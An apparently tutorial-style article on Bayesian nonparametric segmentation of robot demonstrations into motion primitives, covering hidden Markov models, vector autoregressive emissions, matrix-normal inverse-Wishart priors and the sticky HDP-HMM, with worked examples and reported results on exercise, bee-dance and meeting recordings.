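# Bayesian nonparametric segmentation of demonstrations into reusable motion primitives

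## The problem of dividing a demonstration into steps

Learning from demonstration means programming a robot by example. A person performs a task, sensors record the movement, and an algorithm turns the recording into behaviour that the robot can reproduce. Bayesian nonparametric segmentation is a family of statistical methods used between recording and reproduction. These methods divide continuous recordings into pieces and identify which pieces repeat the same movement, without fixing the number of kinds of movement in advance. Researchers in statistics and machine learning built most of the models between 2006 and 2014, partly for problems outside robotics, such as identifying who is speaking when in a recorded meeting.

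Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, start from the observation that experts can usually show a task even if they cannot program it. The teacher may wear motion-capture markers, steer the robot remotely, or take hold of its arm and move it through the task. Each recording, called a demonstration, is a long table of numbers. In *Learning and Generalization of Complex Tasks from Unstructured Demonstrations* (2012), Niekum, Osentoski and colleagues kept eight numbers for every tenth of a second: three for the position of the robot's hand, four for its orientation and one for how far the gripper had closed.

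For a short movement with a clear beginning and end, such as a tennis swing, an algorithm can fit a single controller to the whole recording. Niekum and colleagues argue that this often fails for complex tasks, and that shorter pieces are easier to learn and may be reusable elsewhere. However, it is more natural to demonstrate a task from start to finish than one piece at a time, and dividing the recording by hand is slow and difficult. A good division can depend on how the robot's joints move, how its software represents the world and what it can already do, which an ordinary user has no reason to know. The user would also have to judge how fine the pieces should be, and when two of them are examples of the same skill.

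Professionals also have trouble deciding whether two movements are one step or two. The source recordings for *ManiUnit* (2026), a dataset of robot manipulation skills, sometimes had separate labels for pushing an object into reach and for picking it up. *ManiUnit* merges the two into a single "Pick Up" segment because the push only served the pickup, though keeping them separate would not have been wrong.

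Much of the field works around this problem. *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)^2* (2025) notes that methods for long tasks assume already partitioned demonstrations. Large projects now do much of the partitioning with a model that takes images and text as input. *PDRVLA* (2026), which presents a network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, reuses existing step labels where available and uses such a model to label the rest from about one frame per second. The labels cover about 1.88 million recordings and 20,101 hours. *Cortex* (2026), a framework for long manipulation tasks, finds the boundaries between steps without manual marking but needs an ordered list of step names beforehand. The Bayesian models must find the steps from the movement alone, without any names.

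### Placing cuts and recognising repeats

Suppose a person moves two blocks, one after the other, and each time reaches, grasps, carries and releases. Dividing the demonstration at each change of action gives eight segments. A separate task is to recognise which segments repeat the same action, such as the first and fifth, which are both reaches. This leaves four motion primitives with two examples each. From one reach alone, an algorithm could not tell whether the target was the block or a fixed point in the room. Two reaches that end at different points in the room, but each at a block, are evidence that the target is the block.

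Changepoint detection only divides a recording into segments. A typical version grows a window along the recording and tests whether two simple models fit the data inside it better than one. A clustering algorithm can then group the segments. Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2011), in *A sticky HDP-HMM with application to speaker diarization*, describe the problems with this two-stage method for splitting a meeting by speaker, which has the same structure as the block task because speakers recur. Mistakes in the cuts carry over into the grouping, and the grouping is very sensitive to the threshold for merging two clusters. The method also wastes information, because a clean example of a reach elsewhere could help show where a blurred one ends, but the cuts are already fixed by the time the segments are grouped. This is the main reason for using a model that segments and groups at the same time.

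### The ordinary hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model (HMM) treats the recording as a series of measurements produced by a hidden sequence of modes. At each time step t, the system is in mode zₜ, one of K possible modes, and produces a measurement yₜ. For the block task, K is 4. A transition matrix π gives the probability of each next mode given the current one. The numbers here are invented.

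| From / to | Reach | Grasp | Carry | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Grasp | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Carry | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Release | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

At ten time steps per second, a reach with a 0.05 chance of ending at each step lasts 20 steps on average, or two seconds. The 0.10 in the bottom row is the chance of returning for the next block.

Each mode also has an emission distribution F, which gives the probability of a measurement while that mode is active. A simple choice is a bell curve. The one for reaching might centre on a fast hand and an open gripper, the one for carrying on a fast hand and a gripper closed to the width of a block. Grasping and releasing are more awkward. The hand is nearly still in both, and the gripper passes through the same openings, once on the way shut and once on the way open. An ordinary HMM treats each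 measurement as independent of the others once the mode is known, so its emissions cannot separate closing from opening, and only the transition matrix keeps the two apart. (Vector autoregression, a linear rule that predicts each measurement from the previous ones, is the usual remedy.)

Multiplying everything together gives the joint probability of a recording y and a mode sequence z:

p(y, z) = p(z₁) F(y₁ | z₁) × ∏ₜ π(zₜ₋₁, zₜ) F(yₜ | zₜ), for t = 2 to T.

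A segmentation is a choice of the sequence z, which has a cut wherever its value changes and a repeat wherever it returns to an earlier value. In the formula, moving from carry to release contributes a factor of 0.05, where staying in carry would contribute 0.95. The sequence with the cut is therefore more probable only if the measurements after the cut are more than nineteen times as probable under release as under carry. A brief wobble of the hand will rarely produce a cut for this reason.

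All this assumes that someone has already chosen K. With K set to 3, the model must merge two of the steps. With K set to 8, it can split each reach into acceleration and deceleration. Likelihood alone cannot determine K, because adding a mode never lowers the best attainable likelihood. The standard approach is to fit the model with several values of K and choose the one with the lowest penalised score. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is −2 log L + 2p, where L is the maximised likelihood and p is the number of parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces 2p with p log T, which penalises each parameter more heavily on all but the shortest recordings.

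Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, tested how well criteria such as BIC and AIC choose the number of states when the model is slightly wrong, as it always is with real data. They simulated series of 5,000 observations from processes with exactly two states, 100 series for each of several departures from the textbook HMM, and fitted textbook HMMs with two to five states. When the textbook model was exactly right, BIC chose two states every time. When the durations in one state did not follow the distribution an HMM implies, BIC chose three every time. When measurements within a state depended on their predecessors, which is the case nearest to hand movement, BIC chose three states in 95 of the 100 series, and AIC chose four or five in all of them. Differences between individuals did less harm, and BIC still chose two states in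 79 series. The extra states improved the fit by capturing real structure that the model could not otherwise represent, but they did not correspond to anything that a biologist studying animal movement, the paper's running example, would call a behaviour.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior

Bayesian nonparametric models replace the search over K, the number of modes, with a single model that infers K along with the other unknowns. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (Gershman and Blei, 2011) describes the general method, in which the modeller specifies a process that could have generated the data, including its hidden parts, and then infers the hidden parts from the data.

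The prior is the probability of a hidden explanation before anyone looks at the recording. The likelihood is the probability of the recording if that explanation were true. The posterior is the probability of the explanation given the recording, and by Bayes' rule it is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Suppose one explanation of a demonstration has four modes and another has six, and that the prior favours four modes by ten to one while the likelihood favours six by three to one. The posterior odds are then ten to three for four modes, a probability of about 77% if these are the only candidates. If two more demonstrations each favour six modes by three to one, the odds become 27 to ten for six modes, or about 73%. The prior therefore keeps the set of modes small without fixing its size. However, if the six-mode explanation fits better only because the emission model is crude,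 more data will make the error worse by further raising that explanation's probability.

The term "nonparametric" is misleading, because these models do have parameters, but their number is not fixed and can grow without limit. The prior allows infinitely many modes but puts most of its weight on explanations that use few, and any finite recording uses only finitely many. The posterior then covers both the number of modes and the locations of the cuts, and a later demonstration can add a mode that did not appear in any earlier one. The hierarchical Dirichlet process and the beta process are two ways to build such a prior.

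### Three standards for a good segmentation

A segmentation can be judged by three standards. It predicts well if the fitted model gives high probability to recordings it was not fitted to. It is useful if skills built from its pieces still work when the objects have moved. Its pieces are the intended steps if they match the parts of the task as the demonstrator understands them, such as "grasp the marker". The central question about these models is whether their pieces are the intended steps, which success at prediction and reuse does not guarantee.

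Statisticians know that the best model for prediction may not be the best for other purposes. Fox and colleagues scored their models separately on held-out likelihood and on segmentation accuracy. They remark that redundant states need not matter when averaging over many models, but are unacceptable when the goal is to find out how many people spoke. In their own tests, however, redundant states could hurt prediction as well. Pohle and colleagues go further and say that for forecasting, a model with the wrong number of states can be better if it fits the data more closely.

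In a simulated pick-and-place experiment by Niekum and colleagues, the segments worked well for reuse but did not match the steps a person would probably intend. The robot saw five demonstrations of the same task, which was to pick up a red block, return to a home position, place the red block on a green one, and return home. It then placed the block correctly in four of five new layouts. In the other, the block tumbled off because the camera had seen only part of the green block. The model gave reaching for the red block its own mode but made reaching for the green block part of the placing movement. It also gave picking up and putting down the same mode, since in both the arm goes down, the gripper opens or closes, and the arm comes up. Hand-written controllers supplied the demonstrations, so there was no human intention to compare the segments with, but few people would describe picking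 up and putting down as the same step.

Niekum, Osentoski and colleagues, in *Learning Grounded Finite-State Representations from Unstructured Demonstrations*, assume that repeats of a subtask share motion statistics and that each takes place relative to some object or to the robot itself. Neither assumption concerns the subtask's purpose. Gershman and Blei similarly caution that clusters in psychological data describe the underlying processes only under the hypothesis that such processes exist, and that the clusters need support from further experiments.

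### Measuring agreement: Hamming error

To check a segmentation against the intended steps, researchers need a reference labelling and a score. The usual score is the Hamming error, the share of time steps at which the inferred label disagrees with the reference label. Mode numbers are arbitrary, so reaching could be mode 7 or mode 2 without changing the segmentation. Researchers therefore first pair modes with reference labels, one to one, to maximize agreement. The Hungarian algorithm, also known as Munkres' algorithm, finds this pairing efficiently.

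Here is a ten-step recording of one block:

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | reach | reach | reach | grasp | grasp | carry | carry | carry | release | release |
| Inferred mode | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| After matching | reach | reach | reach | grasp | grasp | carry | carry | carry | carry | grasp |

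The best pairing is 7 with reach, 2 with grasp and 5 with carry, which leaves release unmatched. Eight of the ten steps agree, so the Hamming error is 20%. The score counts the two errors equally, although they differ in kind. At step 9, the cut is late. At step 10, the model has started a new segment but labels the release as another grasp, which is the pick-and-place confusion again.

This error measure also penalizes over-segmentation. If the model had split the reach into mode 7 for steps 1 and 2 and a new mode 8 for step 3, only one of the two modes could pair with "reach", and the error would rise to 30% even though every correct cut was still in place. Someone who wanted a finer division of the task might not consider the split a mistake.

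Fox, Hughes and colleagues (2014), in *Joint Modeling of Multiple Time Series via the Beta Process*, report an error of nearly 20% for their best segmentations of six motion-capture recordings of people doing exercise routines. They measured error against the labels of human annotators, who marked which of 12 exercises was under way at each moment. The annotator and the performer would probably agree about the steps in jumping jacks and squats, but this is much less certain for a task like clearing a table.

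## Describing a movement by a linear rule

An ordinary hidden Markov model gives each mode a fixed bell curve, which describes a hand at rest much better than a hand in motion. Suppose a hand moves along a line from −1 to 1 in 20 steps of 0.1. A single bell curve for the whole reach must have a mean near 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.6 to cover both ends. Because the model treats measurements within a mode as independent, the same positions in shuffled order would be as probable as the smooth reach. The model can fit the reach better by splitting it into several stretches with narrower bell curves, but its modes then represent places along the path.

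Predicting that the hand will be close to where it was one step earlier reduces the error from about 0.6 to 0.1. This makes each measurement almost six times as probable and the whole reach more than 10¹⁵ times as probable.

### The autoregressive rule

Vector autoregression (VAR) builds this kind of prediction into each mode. In mode k, the measurements at time t are

yₜ = Aₖ yₜ₋₁ + eₜ, where eₜ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance Σₖ.

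For d measurements, Aₖ is a d × d matrix. Its diagonal entries determine how much of each measurement carries over to the next step, and the other entries let one measurement affect another, such as hand height helping to predict the gripper opening. The covariance Σₖ gives the typical size of the prediction errors and how errors in different measurements are correlated. Setting Aₖ to zero makes the emissions independent across time steps, with a normal distribution centred on zero.

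A rule of order r uses the last r measurements, each with its own matrix:

yₜ = A₁,ₖ yₜ₋₁ + … + Aᵣ,ₖ yₜ₋ᵣ + eₜ.

The second order matters for movement because two successive positions reveal a velocity. The rule yₜ = 2yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ continues any straight line at constant speed without error, which a first-order rule on positions alone generally cannot do. (Switching linear dynamical systems, which place a hidden trajectory behind noisy measurements, and Gaussian process emissions, which allow curved rules, extend the same idea.)

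Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2010), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, compared these emissions on simulated data. Their baseline was an HMM on first differences, the changes from one measurement to the next, which imitates a first-order VAR with A fixed at the identity matrix. The models that learned A had much lower Hamming errors. The data came from switching linear processes, which favoured these models, but the comparison shows that assuming each position stays close to the last is a poor substitute for a learned rule when the true rules differ from that assumption. On data from second-order rules, a second-order model also did significantly better than a first-order one.

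Fox and colleagues also tested higher-order models on real data from honey bee dances, which alternate between turning left, turning right and a "waggle" in a roughly straight line. They fitted models to the first half of a dance and predicted the second half. A seventh-order model predicted better only with a prior that pushes unneeded lag matrices towards zero. With that prior, a second-order model relied on one lag for two of the three dances and on both lags for the third. A separate analysis of the human-labelled segments identified the turns as first-order and the waggle as second-order.

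### The number of parameters in a mode

For d measurements, a first-order rule has d² parameters in A and d(d + 1)/2 in Σ, which is symmetric. Niekum and colleagues recorded eight measurements of one robot arm and chose a first-order rule, which has 64 + 36 = 100 parameters per mode. A second-order rule would have 164. The exercise recordings have 12 measurements, so a first-order rule for them has 222 parameters per mode.

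A two-second reach recorded at ten steps per second gives only 160 numbers, which is very little data for estimating 100 parameters. Pooling several examples of the same movement helps, as do reducing the number of measurements and using a prior on the parameters. *Subsecond Analysis of Locomotor Activity in Parkinsonian Mice* compressed the animals' postures to five components before fitting an autoregressive HMM. A first-order rule for five components has 40 parameters.

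### The prior on A and Σ

The usual choice is the matrix-normal inverse-Wishart prior, which has two parts:

Σₖ ~ IW(n₀, S₀)
Aₖ | Σₖ ~ MN(M, Σₖ, L)

The inverse-Wishart distribution (IW) is a distribution over covariance matrices. The matrix-normal distribution (MN) is a bell curve over matrices. With a single measurement, the second line reduces to an ordinary bell curve for the number a, with mean M and variance σ²/L. (Some papers write K for L.)

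The table lists the values that Fox, Sudderth and colleagues used for six exercise recordings in *Sharing Features among Dynamical Systems with Beta Processes*.

| Setting | What it controls | Value |
|---|---|---|
| M | The expected A | 0 |
| L | How tightly the prior holds A to M; larger is tighter | 0.1 × identity matrix |
| S₀ | The expected size and shape of the noise | 5 × covariance of first differences |
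| n₀ | How tightly the prior holds Σ to that expectation | d + 2 |

The prior mean of Σ is S₀/(n₀ − d − 1), so n₀ = d + 2 makes it equal to S₀. This is the weakest whole-number setting for which the mean exists. Taken literally, M = 0 predicts that a hand will return to its average position from anywhere within a tenth of a second, which is a strange expectation. The 2010 paper justifies this choice because it centres the prior on stable rules, under which the measurements do not grow without bound, while leaving substantial probability for other rules. With L as small as 0.1, the data from a short movement easily outweigh M.

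S₀ has more influence. Fox and colleagues set it to 0.75 times the covariance of the first differences for simulated data. For the exercise data, they raised the factor to 5 to allow more variability within a behaviour. Since the spread of A around M also depends on Σ, a larger S₀ loosens the prior on A as well. Niekum and colleagues reused the exercise settings for their real robot but had to adjust this prior for their simulated one, whose data had quite different statistics.

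### Integrating out A and Σ

The prior has this form because it is conjugate to the VAR likelihood, so the posterior has the same form as the prior. The model can therefore average exactly over all possible values of A and Σ and compare segmentations without fixing any one rule.

Let Y be the matrix whose n columns are all the measurements assigned to a mode, from any segment or demonstration, and let X hold the measurement that came just before each of them. (For order r, each column of X stacks the previous r measurements.) Three matrices summarise the data and the prior:

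P = XXᵀ + L
Q = YXᵀ + ML
R = YYᵀ + MLMᵀ − QP⁻¹Qᵀ

For a fixed Σ, multiplying the likelihood by the prior on A gives the exponential of a quadratic expression in A. Completing the square puts its peak at QP⁻¹, which is the least-squares estimate pulled slightly towards M, and leaves R as the residual. Integrating over A is then a standard Gaussian integral:

p(Y | Σ) = (2π)^(−nd/2) det(Σ)^(−n/2) [det(L)/det(P)]^(d/2) exp(−½ tr(Σ⁻¹R)).

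As a function of Σ, this has the same shape as the inverse-Wishart prior. Multiplying by that prior and integrating over Σ gives the marginal likelihood of the mode:

m(Y) = π^(−nd/2) × Γ_d((n + n₀)/2) / Γ_d(n₀/2) × det(S₀)^(n₀/2) / det(S₀ + R)^((n + n₀)/2) × [det(L)/det(P)]^(d/2).

Γ_d is the multivariate gamma function, a generalisation of the factorial. (The formula in the 2014 paper by Fox and colleagues contains misprints, including a missing S₀. The form here follows from the derivation in the 2010 paper.)

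The factor with R is larger when a mode's rule predicts its data well. The last factor shrinks as data accumulate and acts as a penalty for fitting a matrix A. This penalty applies once if two segments share a mode and twice if they have separate modes. Separate modes are therefore worthwhile only if they reduce the residual enough to offset the second penalty. Given a mode sequence, the probability of the whole recording is the product of m(Y) over the modes.

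### What preprocessing changes

Before fitting, researchers usually reduce the recording to ten measurements per second, subtract the mean, and rescale. The exercise recordings were made at 120 frames per second, and Fox and colleagues averaged each block of 12 frames. At the original rate, a hand barely moves between frames, so nearly the same rule, that the hand stays where it is, would fit every movement. Averaging leaves more time between measurements, which makes the rules for different movements easier to tell apart, but it also blurs anything much shorter than a tenth of a second, such as the moment a gripper taps a table.

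Fox and colleagues scaled each measurement so that its first differences had a variance of 1, as did Niekum and colleagues. One unit is then a typical change per step, whether the original measurement was in metres or in degrees of gripper closure. If all recordings share the same scaling, A and Σ change units to match, and the ranking of segmentations by likelihood stays the same. The scaling matters for the prior, because a single value of L then suits every measurement. Scaling each demonstration separately, by contrast, would give a slow performance and a fast one steps of the same size.

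Subtracting the mean has a larger effect because it sets which value counts as zero. A linear rule with no constant term moves the measurement towards zero if a is below 1 and away from zero if a is above 1.

### Two opposite reaches with the same likelihood

Flipping the sign of every y turns the earlier reach from −1 to 1 into a reach from 1 to −1. It also flips the sign of every prediction error yₜ − a yₜ₋₁, but leaves the squared errors unchanged. Since the likelihood depends on the errors only through their squares, the two reaches have the same likelihood for every value of a and σ², although the hand moves in opposite directions.

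The table gives the best-fitting rule for these two reaches and for two others that lie to one side of zero. Each reach has 20 steps of 0.1.

| Reach | Best a | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.985 | 0.100 |
| 1 to −1 | 0.985 | 0.100 |
| 0 to 2 | 1.077 | 0.052 |
| 2 to 0 | 0.927 | 0.048 |

In the first two rows, the noise is almost as large as the step. The rule treats the steady velocity as noise that happens to have the same sign 20 times in a row. In the last two rows, the rule separates the reaches, but only by whether they move away from the average position or towards it. A reach from 0 to −2 would have the same rule as the reach from 0 to 2.

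After scaling, the first two reaches run between −10 and 10 in steps of 1. With M = 0, L = 0.1, n₀ = 3 and S₀ = 0.75, the settings that Fox and colleagues used for simulated data, their marginal likelihood is about 300 times as high in one shared mode as in two separate ones, before accounting for the prior on transitions. More examples of each reach would only raise this ratio, and no other choice of M, L, S₀ or n₀ could make the two reaches look different.

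Raising the order of the rule does not help to distinguish direction, because the second-order rule that continues straight lines fits both reaches perfectly. Adding a constant term does help. In yₜ = a yₜ₋₁ + b + eₜ, b must be 0.1 for the first reach and −0.1 for the second. The rule that Niekum and colleagues used has no constant term, but the autoregressive rules in *Keypoint-MoSeq*, a later program for dividing animal behaviour into short units, include one.

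With several measurements, the symmetry is exact only if all of them flip together. An HMM with independent emissions could not distinguish opening the gripper from closing it, and neither could a VAR without a constant if the gripper were the only measurement. However, the hand is usually low during both actions, and its steady, below-average height can replace the missing constant, so that one matrix fits closing and another fits opening. A steady measurement that acts as the constant can also hide a difference between movements. Suppose the hand reaches to the right with the gripper open and carries a block back to the left with the gripper closed. If the two gripper positions are equally far from their average, the movements are exact mirror images in these two measurements, and one rule fits both.

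### Speed, goals, contact and purpose

A change in speed mostly affects the noise. If the hand moves from −10 to 10 in 10 steps instead of 20, the best value of a hardly changes, but the noise doubles. With the same settings as before, the marginal likelihood for one slow and one fast reach is still about 15 times higher with a shared mode than with separate modes. With five reaches at each speed, it is more than 10,000 times higher with separate modes. Niekum and colleagues found that their model recognised the same movements in a faster demonstration, but only one of their five demonstrations was faster, so the effect of a larger mixture of speeds is less clear.

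A goal is harder to represent. A stable rule without a constant has one resting point, the average position, so it cannot encode a target such as a cup on the left or a marker on the right. This can be useful, since reaches to different objects may then share a mode, and Niekum and colleagues look for each segment's target afterwards. They describe their segmentation as based on changes of state rather than absolute values, which would be strictly true only if A were the identity matrix. For any other A, moving the same reach to another part of the table changes its likelihood, as the reaches from −1 to 1 and from 0 to 2 show.

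Honey bee dances illustrate how much the choice of origin and orientation can matter. Without labels, the model of Fox and colleagues matched 88 to 93% of the human labels in three dance sequences but only 43 to 47% in the other three, where the head angle varied greatly between waggles. Extra waggle modes caused many of the errors, though noisier tracking also contributed. For a second analysis, the researchers aligned the waggles by hand, gave each mode a constant term, and supplied the labels of the other five sequences. Accuracy on two of the difficult sequences rose to 86% and 82%, though the labels must account for some of that improvement.

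Contact affects a VAR on position only if it changes how the hand moves. Pressing lightly on a surface and hovering just above it can produce the same position recording. *Robot Introspection with Bayesian Nonparametric Vector Autoregressive Hidden Markov Models* (2017) fits the same kind of rule to the forces and torques that a robot measures as it snaps two parts together. This makes contact detectable, but it requires a force sensor.

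The rule does not represent a movement's purpose, because neither A nor Σ refers to an object or an outcome. Movements with similar statistics can therefore share a mode even if they serve different purposes. Niekum and colleagues' model, for example, put reaching for a marker and drawing an X with it in the same mode. A single intended step can also be split into two modes if people perform it differently. Fox and colleagues attributed some of the split behaviours in the exercise recordings to differences in style, such as knee raises with and without upper-body movement.

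## The sticky hierarchical Dirichlet process model

Besides the marginal likelihood m(Y), the model needs a prior on mode sequences, which controls how readily new modes appear and how long each one lasts. Because the number of modes K is not fixed, this must be a prior on a transition matrix with infinitely many rows and columns.

### A weighted list of modes

The construction starts with a stick of length 1. Break off a random fraction v₁ and call its length β₁, the overall weight of mode 1. Break a fraction v₂ off what remains to get β₂, and continue forever:

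vₖ ~ Beta(1, γ)
βₖ = vₖ (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₖ₋₁).

Beta(1, γ) is a distribution over fractions with mean 1/(1 + γ), so a small γ means large pieces. With γ = 1, the average weights begin 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, and the first five modes hold about 97% of the stick. With γ = 4, the average weights begin 0.2, 0.16, 0.128, and the first five modes hold about 67%. This stick-breaking construction is usually written β ~ GEM(γ), after Griffiths, Engen and McCloskey.

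Each mode also needs a movement rule θₖ, which for a VAR consists of Aₖ and Σₖ. The rules are independent draws from a base distribution H, such as the matrix-normal inverse-Wishart prior. The weights and rules together form one draw from a Dirichlet process, written DP(γ, H). Sampling twice from this weighted list of rules can return the same rule, so a movement can recur, whereas two draws from H would never match exactly because H is continuous.

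Averaging over all possible weights gives a simple formula for the next sample. If N samples have already come from the list, nₖ of them from mode k, then the next one is

mode k with probability nₖ/(N + γ), or a new mode with probability γ/(N + γ).

This is the Chinese restaurant process, named after an analogy in which each new customer prefers the fuller tables. With γ = 1 and two modes already sampled six and three times, their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, with 0.1 left for a new mode. The prior favours a small set because frequent modes become more likely to recur, and the expected number of modes grows only logarithmically, to about five after 100 samples and seven and a half after 1,000. However, the preference depends only on frequency, so a step that occurs once in a task, such as pressing a switch, starts at a disadvantage however important it is to the demonstrator.

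### Why the rows need a second level

If we extended this to a transition matrix by giving each row its own Dirichlet process with base H, no two rows would have a rule in common. Beal, Ghahramani and Rasmussen point out in *The Infinite Hidden Markov Model* that the sequence would then never return to any mode, because a mode on its first visit has no earlier transitions to reuse and so is always followed by another new mode. The model could divide a demonstration into segments but could never assign two segments to the same mode.

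Teh, Jordan and colleagues (2005), in *Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes*, solve this by replacing H, at the level of the rows, with the shared list. Row j is then

πⱼ ~ DP(α, β).

All rows now share the same modes and differ only in their weights. The mean of πⱼₖ is βₖ, and its variance is βₖ(1 − βₖ)/(α + 1). For a mode with βₖ = 0.2, the standard deviation across rows is 0.04 when α = 100, so the rows are nearly identical. When α = 1, it is 0.28, and a typical row puts most of its weight on one or two modes. Such rows suit a task with a fairly fixed order, in which each action has only one or two likely successors.

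The complete hierarchical Dirichlet process HMM, or HDP-HMM, draws β and the rules once, draws a row for each mode, and then generates the recording by moving from mode to mode according to the rows.

In their 2011 paper on speaker labelling, Fox and colleagues tested whether the shared list helps. They simulated a process with one main state and eight others, most of which led back to the main state, and compared the HDP-HMM with a model that gave each row an independent prior favouring few destinations. The HDP-HMM consistently used fewer states and predicted new sequences better. A robot that returns to a home position after every action produces such transitions. Independent rows can do just as well when states do not share destinations or when the measurements alone clearly separate the states.

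### Redundant modes and flickering

Real movements stay in the same mode for many time steps. At ten measurements per second, a two-second reach has about 19 transitions that stay in its mode and one that leaves. The HDP-HMM has no term that favors staying, so its prior mean probability of staying in mode j is βⱼ, the same as that of entering mode j from any other mode.

Once the rows are averaged out, the probability of moving from mode j to mode k, given the transitions so far, is

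(nⱼₖ + αβₖ)/(nⱼ + α),

where nⱼₖ counts earlier moves from j to k and nⱼ counts all earlier moves from j. Take α = 1 and two modes, A and B, each with β = 0.2. After ten stays in A, the probability of another stay is 10.2/11, or 0.93. After ten moves from A to B, the probability of another such move is also 0.93. The rich-get-richer rule therefore reinforces flickering as strongly as it reinforces persistence.

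Over 20 transitions that begin in A, the prior makes staying in A throughout only about 17 times as probable as strict alternation between A and B. Alternation becomes the more probable of the two in the posterior if it makes the measurements about 15% more probable per time step, and a little unmodelled structure in a movement can easily produce that difference. Strict alternation is only one of about a million ways to divide 20 steps between two modes, so flickering sequences can together hold much of the posterior probability even if none is very probable alone.

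Fox and colleagues demonstrated the problem on data from five states with a self-transition probability of 0.98, or an average stay of 50 steps. Each state produced one of 20 symbols at every step. After 30,000 iterations of the fitting algorithm, the HDP-HMM still inferred sequences that switched rapidly among redundant states. The fragmented model also gave a lower likelihood for ten new sequences from the same process.

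Symbols are a hard case because symbol 3 is no closer to symbol 4 than to symbol 17, so the measurements don't show which symbols belong together. With three well-separated Gaussian states and the same persistence, similar values helped hold each state together, and the models differed mainly in how quickly they reached a good segmentation. When each state was a mixture of up to ten Gaussians, the rapid switching returned, but predictions were only slightly worse.

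Movement data could fit either side of this comparison. A VAR groups measurements by how well one rule predicts them, which is a kind of similarity, but the rules for different movements can overlap heavily. Fox and colleagues say their remedy was partly inspired by using the HDP-HMM as a prior for switching linear dynamical systems, where the hidden trajectory makes the problem worse.

### Adding stickiness

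The sticky HDP-HMM adds a weight κ to the self-transition in every row:

πⱼ ~ DP(α + κ, (αβ + κδⱼ)/(α + κ)),

where δⱼ is a distribution with all its weight on mode j. The mean transition probability becomes

E[πⱼₖ] = (αβₖ + κδ(j,k))/(α + κ),

where δ(j,k) is 1 if j and k are the same mode and 0 otherwise. Setting κ to zero gives back the original model. In the formula for the next transition, κ is added to the count of stays, so κ = 9 has the same effect as nine stays in each mode before the recording begins.

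The table shows the effect for a mode with βⱼ = 0.2 and α = 1, at ten measurements per second.

| κ | Mean self-transition probability | Duration at that probability | Chance that the self-transition probability exceeds 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.25 steps (0.125 seconds) | 4% |
| 9 | 0.92 | 12.5 steps (1.25 seconds) | 71% |

The durations are calculated as 1/(1 − p), with the prior mean as p, and are not averages over the prior. The average duration is infinite for both values of κ because, with α this small, enough rows have a self-transition probability very close to 1. The last column is more informative. In a task with four such modes, the chance that all four persist this strongly rises from about two in a million to about one in four.

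With κ = 9, the sticky prior makes 20 stays about three trillion times as probable as 20 alternations between A and B. To outweigh this, alternation has to fit each measurement more than four times as well as staying does, compared with 15% better without stickiness.

Once a mode has plenty of data, κ barely affects its estimated persistence. If 95 of 100 observed transitions from a mode are stays, the estimate is 0.943 with κ = 0 and 0.947 with κ = 9. What κ mainly changes is which mode sequences are plausible in the first place, and hence where the cuts fall. (Its effect on real segmentations, along with that of γ and α, comes later.)

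A strong preference for staying in the same mode could hide brief movements. Fox and colleagues checked this with four simulated states that each had a self-transition probability of only 0.4. They inferred α + κ and the proportion ρ = κ/(α + κ) from the data instead of fixing κ. The inferred ρ was low, and the sticky model recovered the fast switching as quickly as the original model, though with more variation between runs. This shows that the model can learn how persistent a whole recording is. The result is less reassuring for a recording that mixes long and short actions, because all modes share one κ. Fox and colleagues considered separate values unnecessary for speakers, whose turns have similar expected lengths, but a person clearing a table may take half a second to grasp a plate and three seconds to carry it.

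The form of the durations is another limitation. In any HMM, the probability of a duration falls by a constant factor with each extra step, so the single most probable duration is one step, whatever the value of κ. Fox and colleagues found that speaking turns fit this pattern reasonably well, which was their reason for preferring κ to a more complicated model. A reach has a typical length and almost never ends after a tenth of a second. (*Infinite Structured Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2014) gives the alternative, which is to model durations explicitly.)

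### Results on recorded meetings

The main test of the sticky model on real data used 21 recorded meetings from evaluations by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The model was not given the number of speakers, which was usually between four and six. Fox and colleagues averaged sound features over quarter-second blocks and allowed each mode a mixture of bell curves, since one voice makes many sounds. The diarization error rate in the table is closely related to the Hamming error.

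| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Sticky HDP-HMM, mixture for each speaker | 17.84% |
| Best system in the 2007 NIST competition | 18.37% |
| HDP-HMM without stickiness, mixture for each speaker | 23.91% |
| Sticky HDP-HMM, one bell curve for each speaker | 34.97% |
| HDP-HMM without stickiness, one bell curve for each speaker | 36.89% |
| Mixture model that ignores the order of the measurements | 72.67% |

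With this preprocessing, no method could have achieved an error below 10.57%. The sticky model's narrow win over the competition system depends on one meeting, for which the researchers ran the model five times as long as for the others. Without the longer run, its error was 19.01%. The competition system needed extensive tuning on similar recordings, whereas the sticky model inferred its settings separately for each meeting. But the researchers gave ρ a prior concentrated tightly around 0.99, so they had largely assumed in advance that whoever is speaking will keep speaking.

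The emission model mattered more than stickiness. Allowing a mixture of bell curves for each speaker halved the sticky model's error, while adding stickiness to the model with one bell curve per speaker reduced the error by only two percentage points. If one bell curve does not fit a speaker's voice, extra modes improve the fit so much that stickiness cannot prevent them. The same is probably true of a movement that no single linear rule describes. A flexible emission model still needs stickiness, because without it two sounds from one person could be either two parts of one mode or two alternating modes.

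The model without stickiness almost always reached a higher likelihood on the meetings because its redundant modes followed the recording more closely, but it labelled the speakers less accurately. Choosing the segmentation with the highest likelihood would have favoured the less accurate model, so for each meeting the researchers picked the sampled segmentation that agreed best on average with the others.

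### From the infinite HMM to robots

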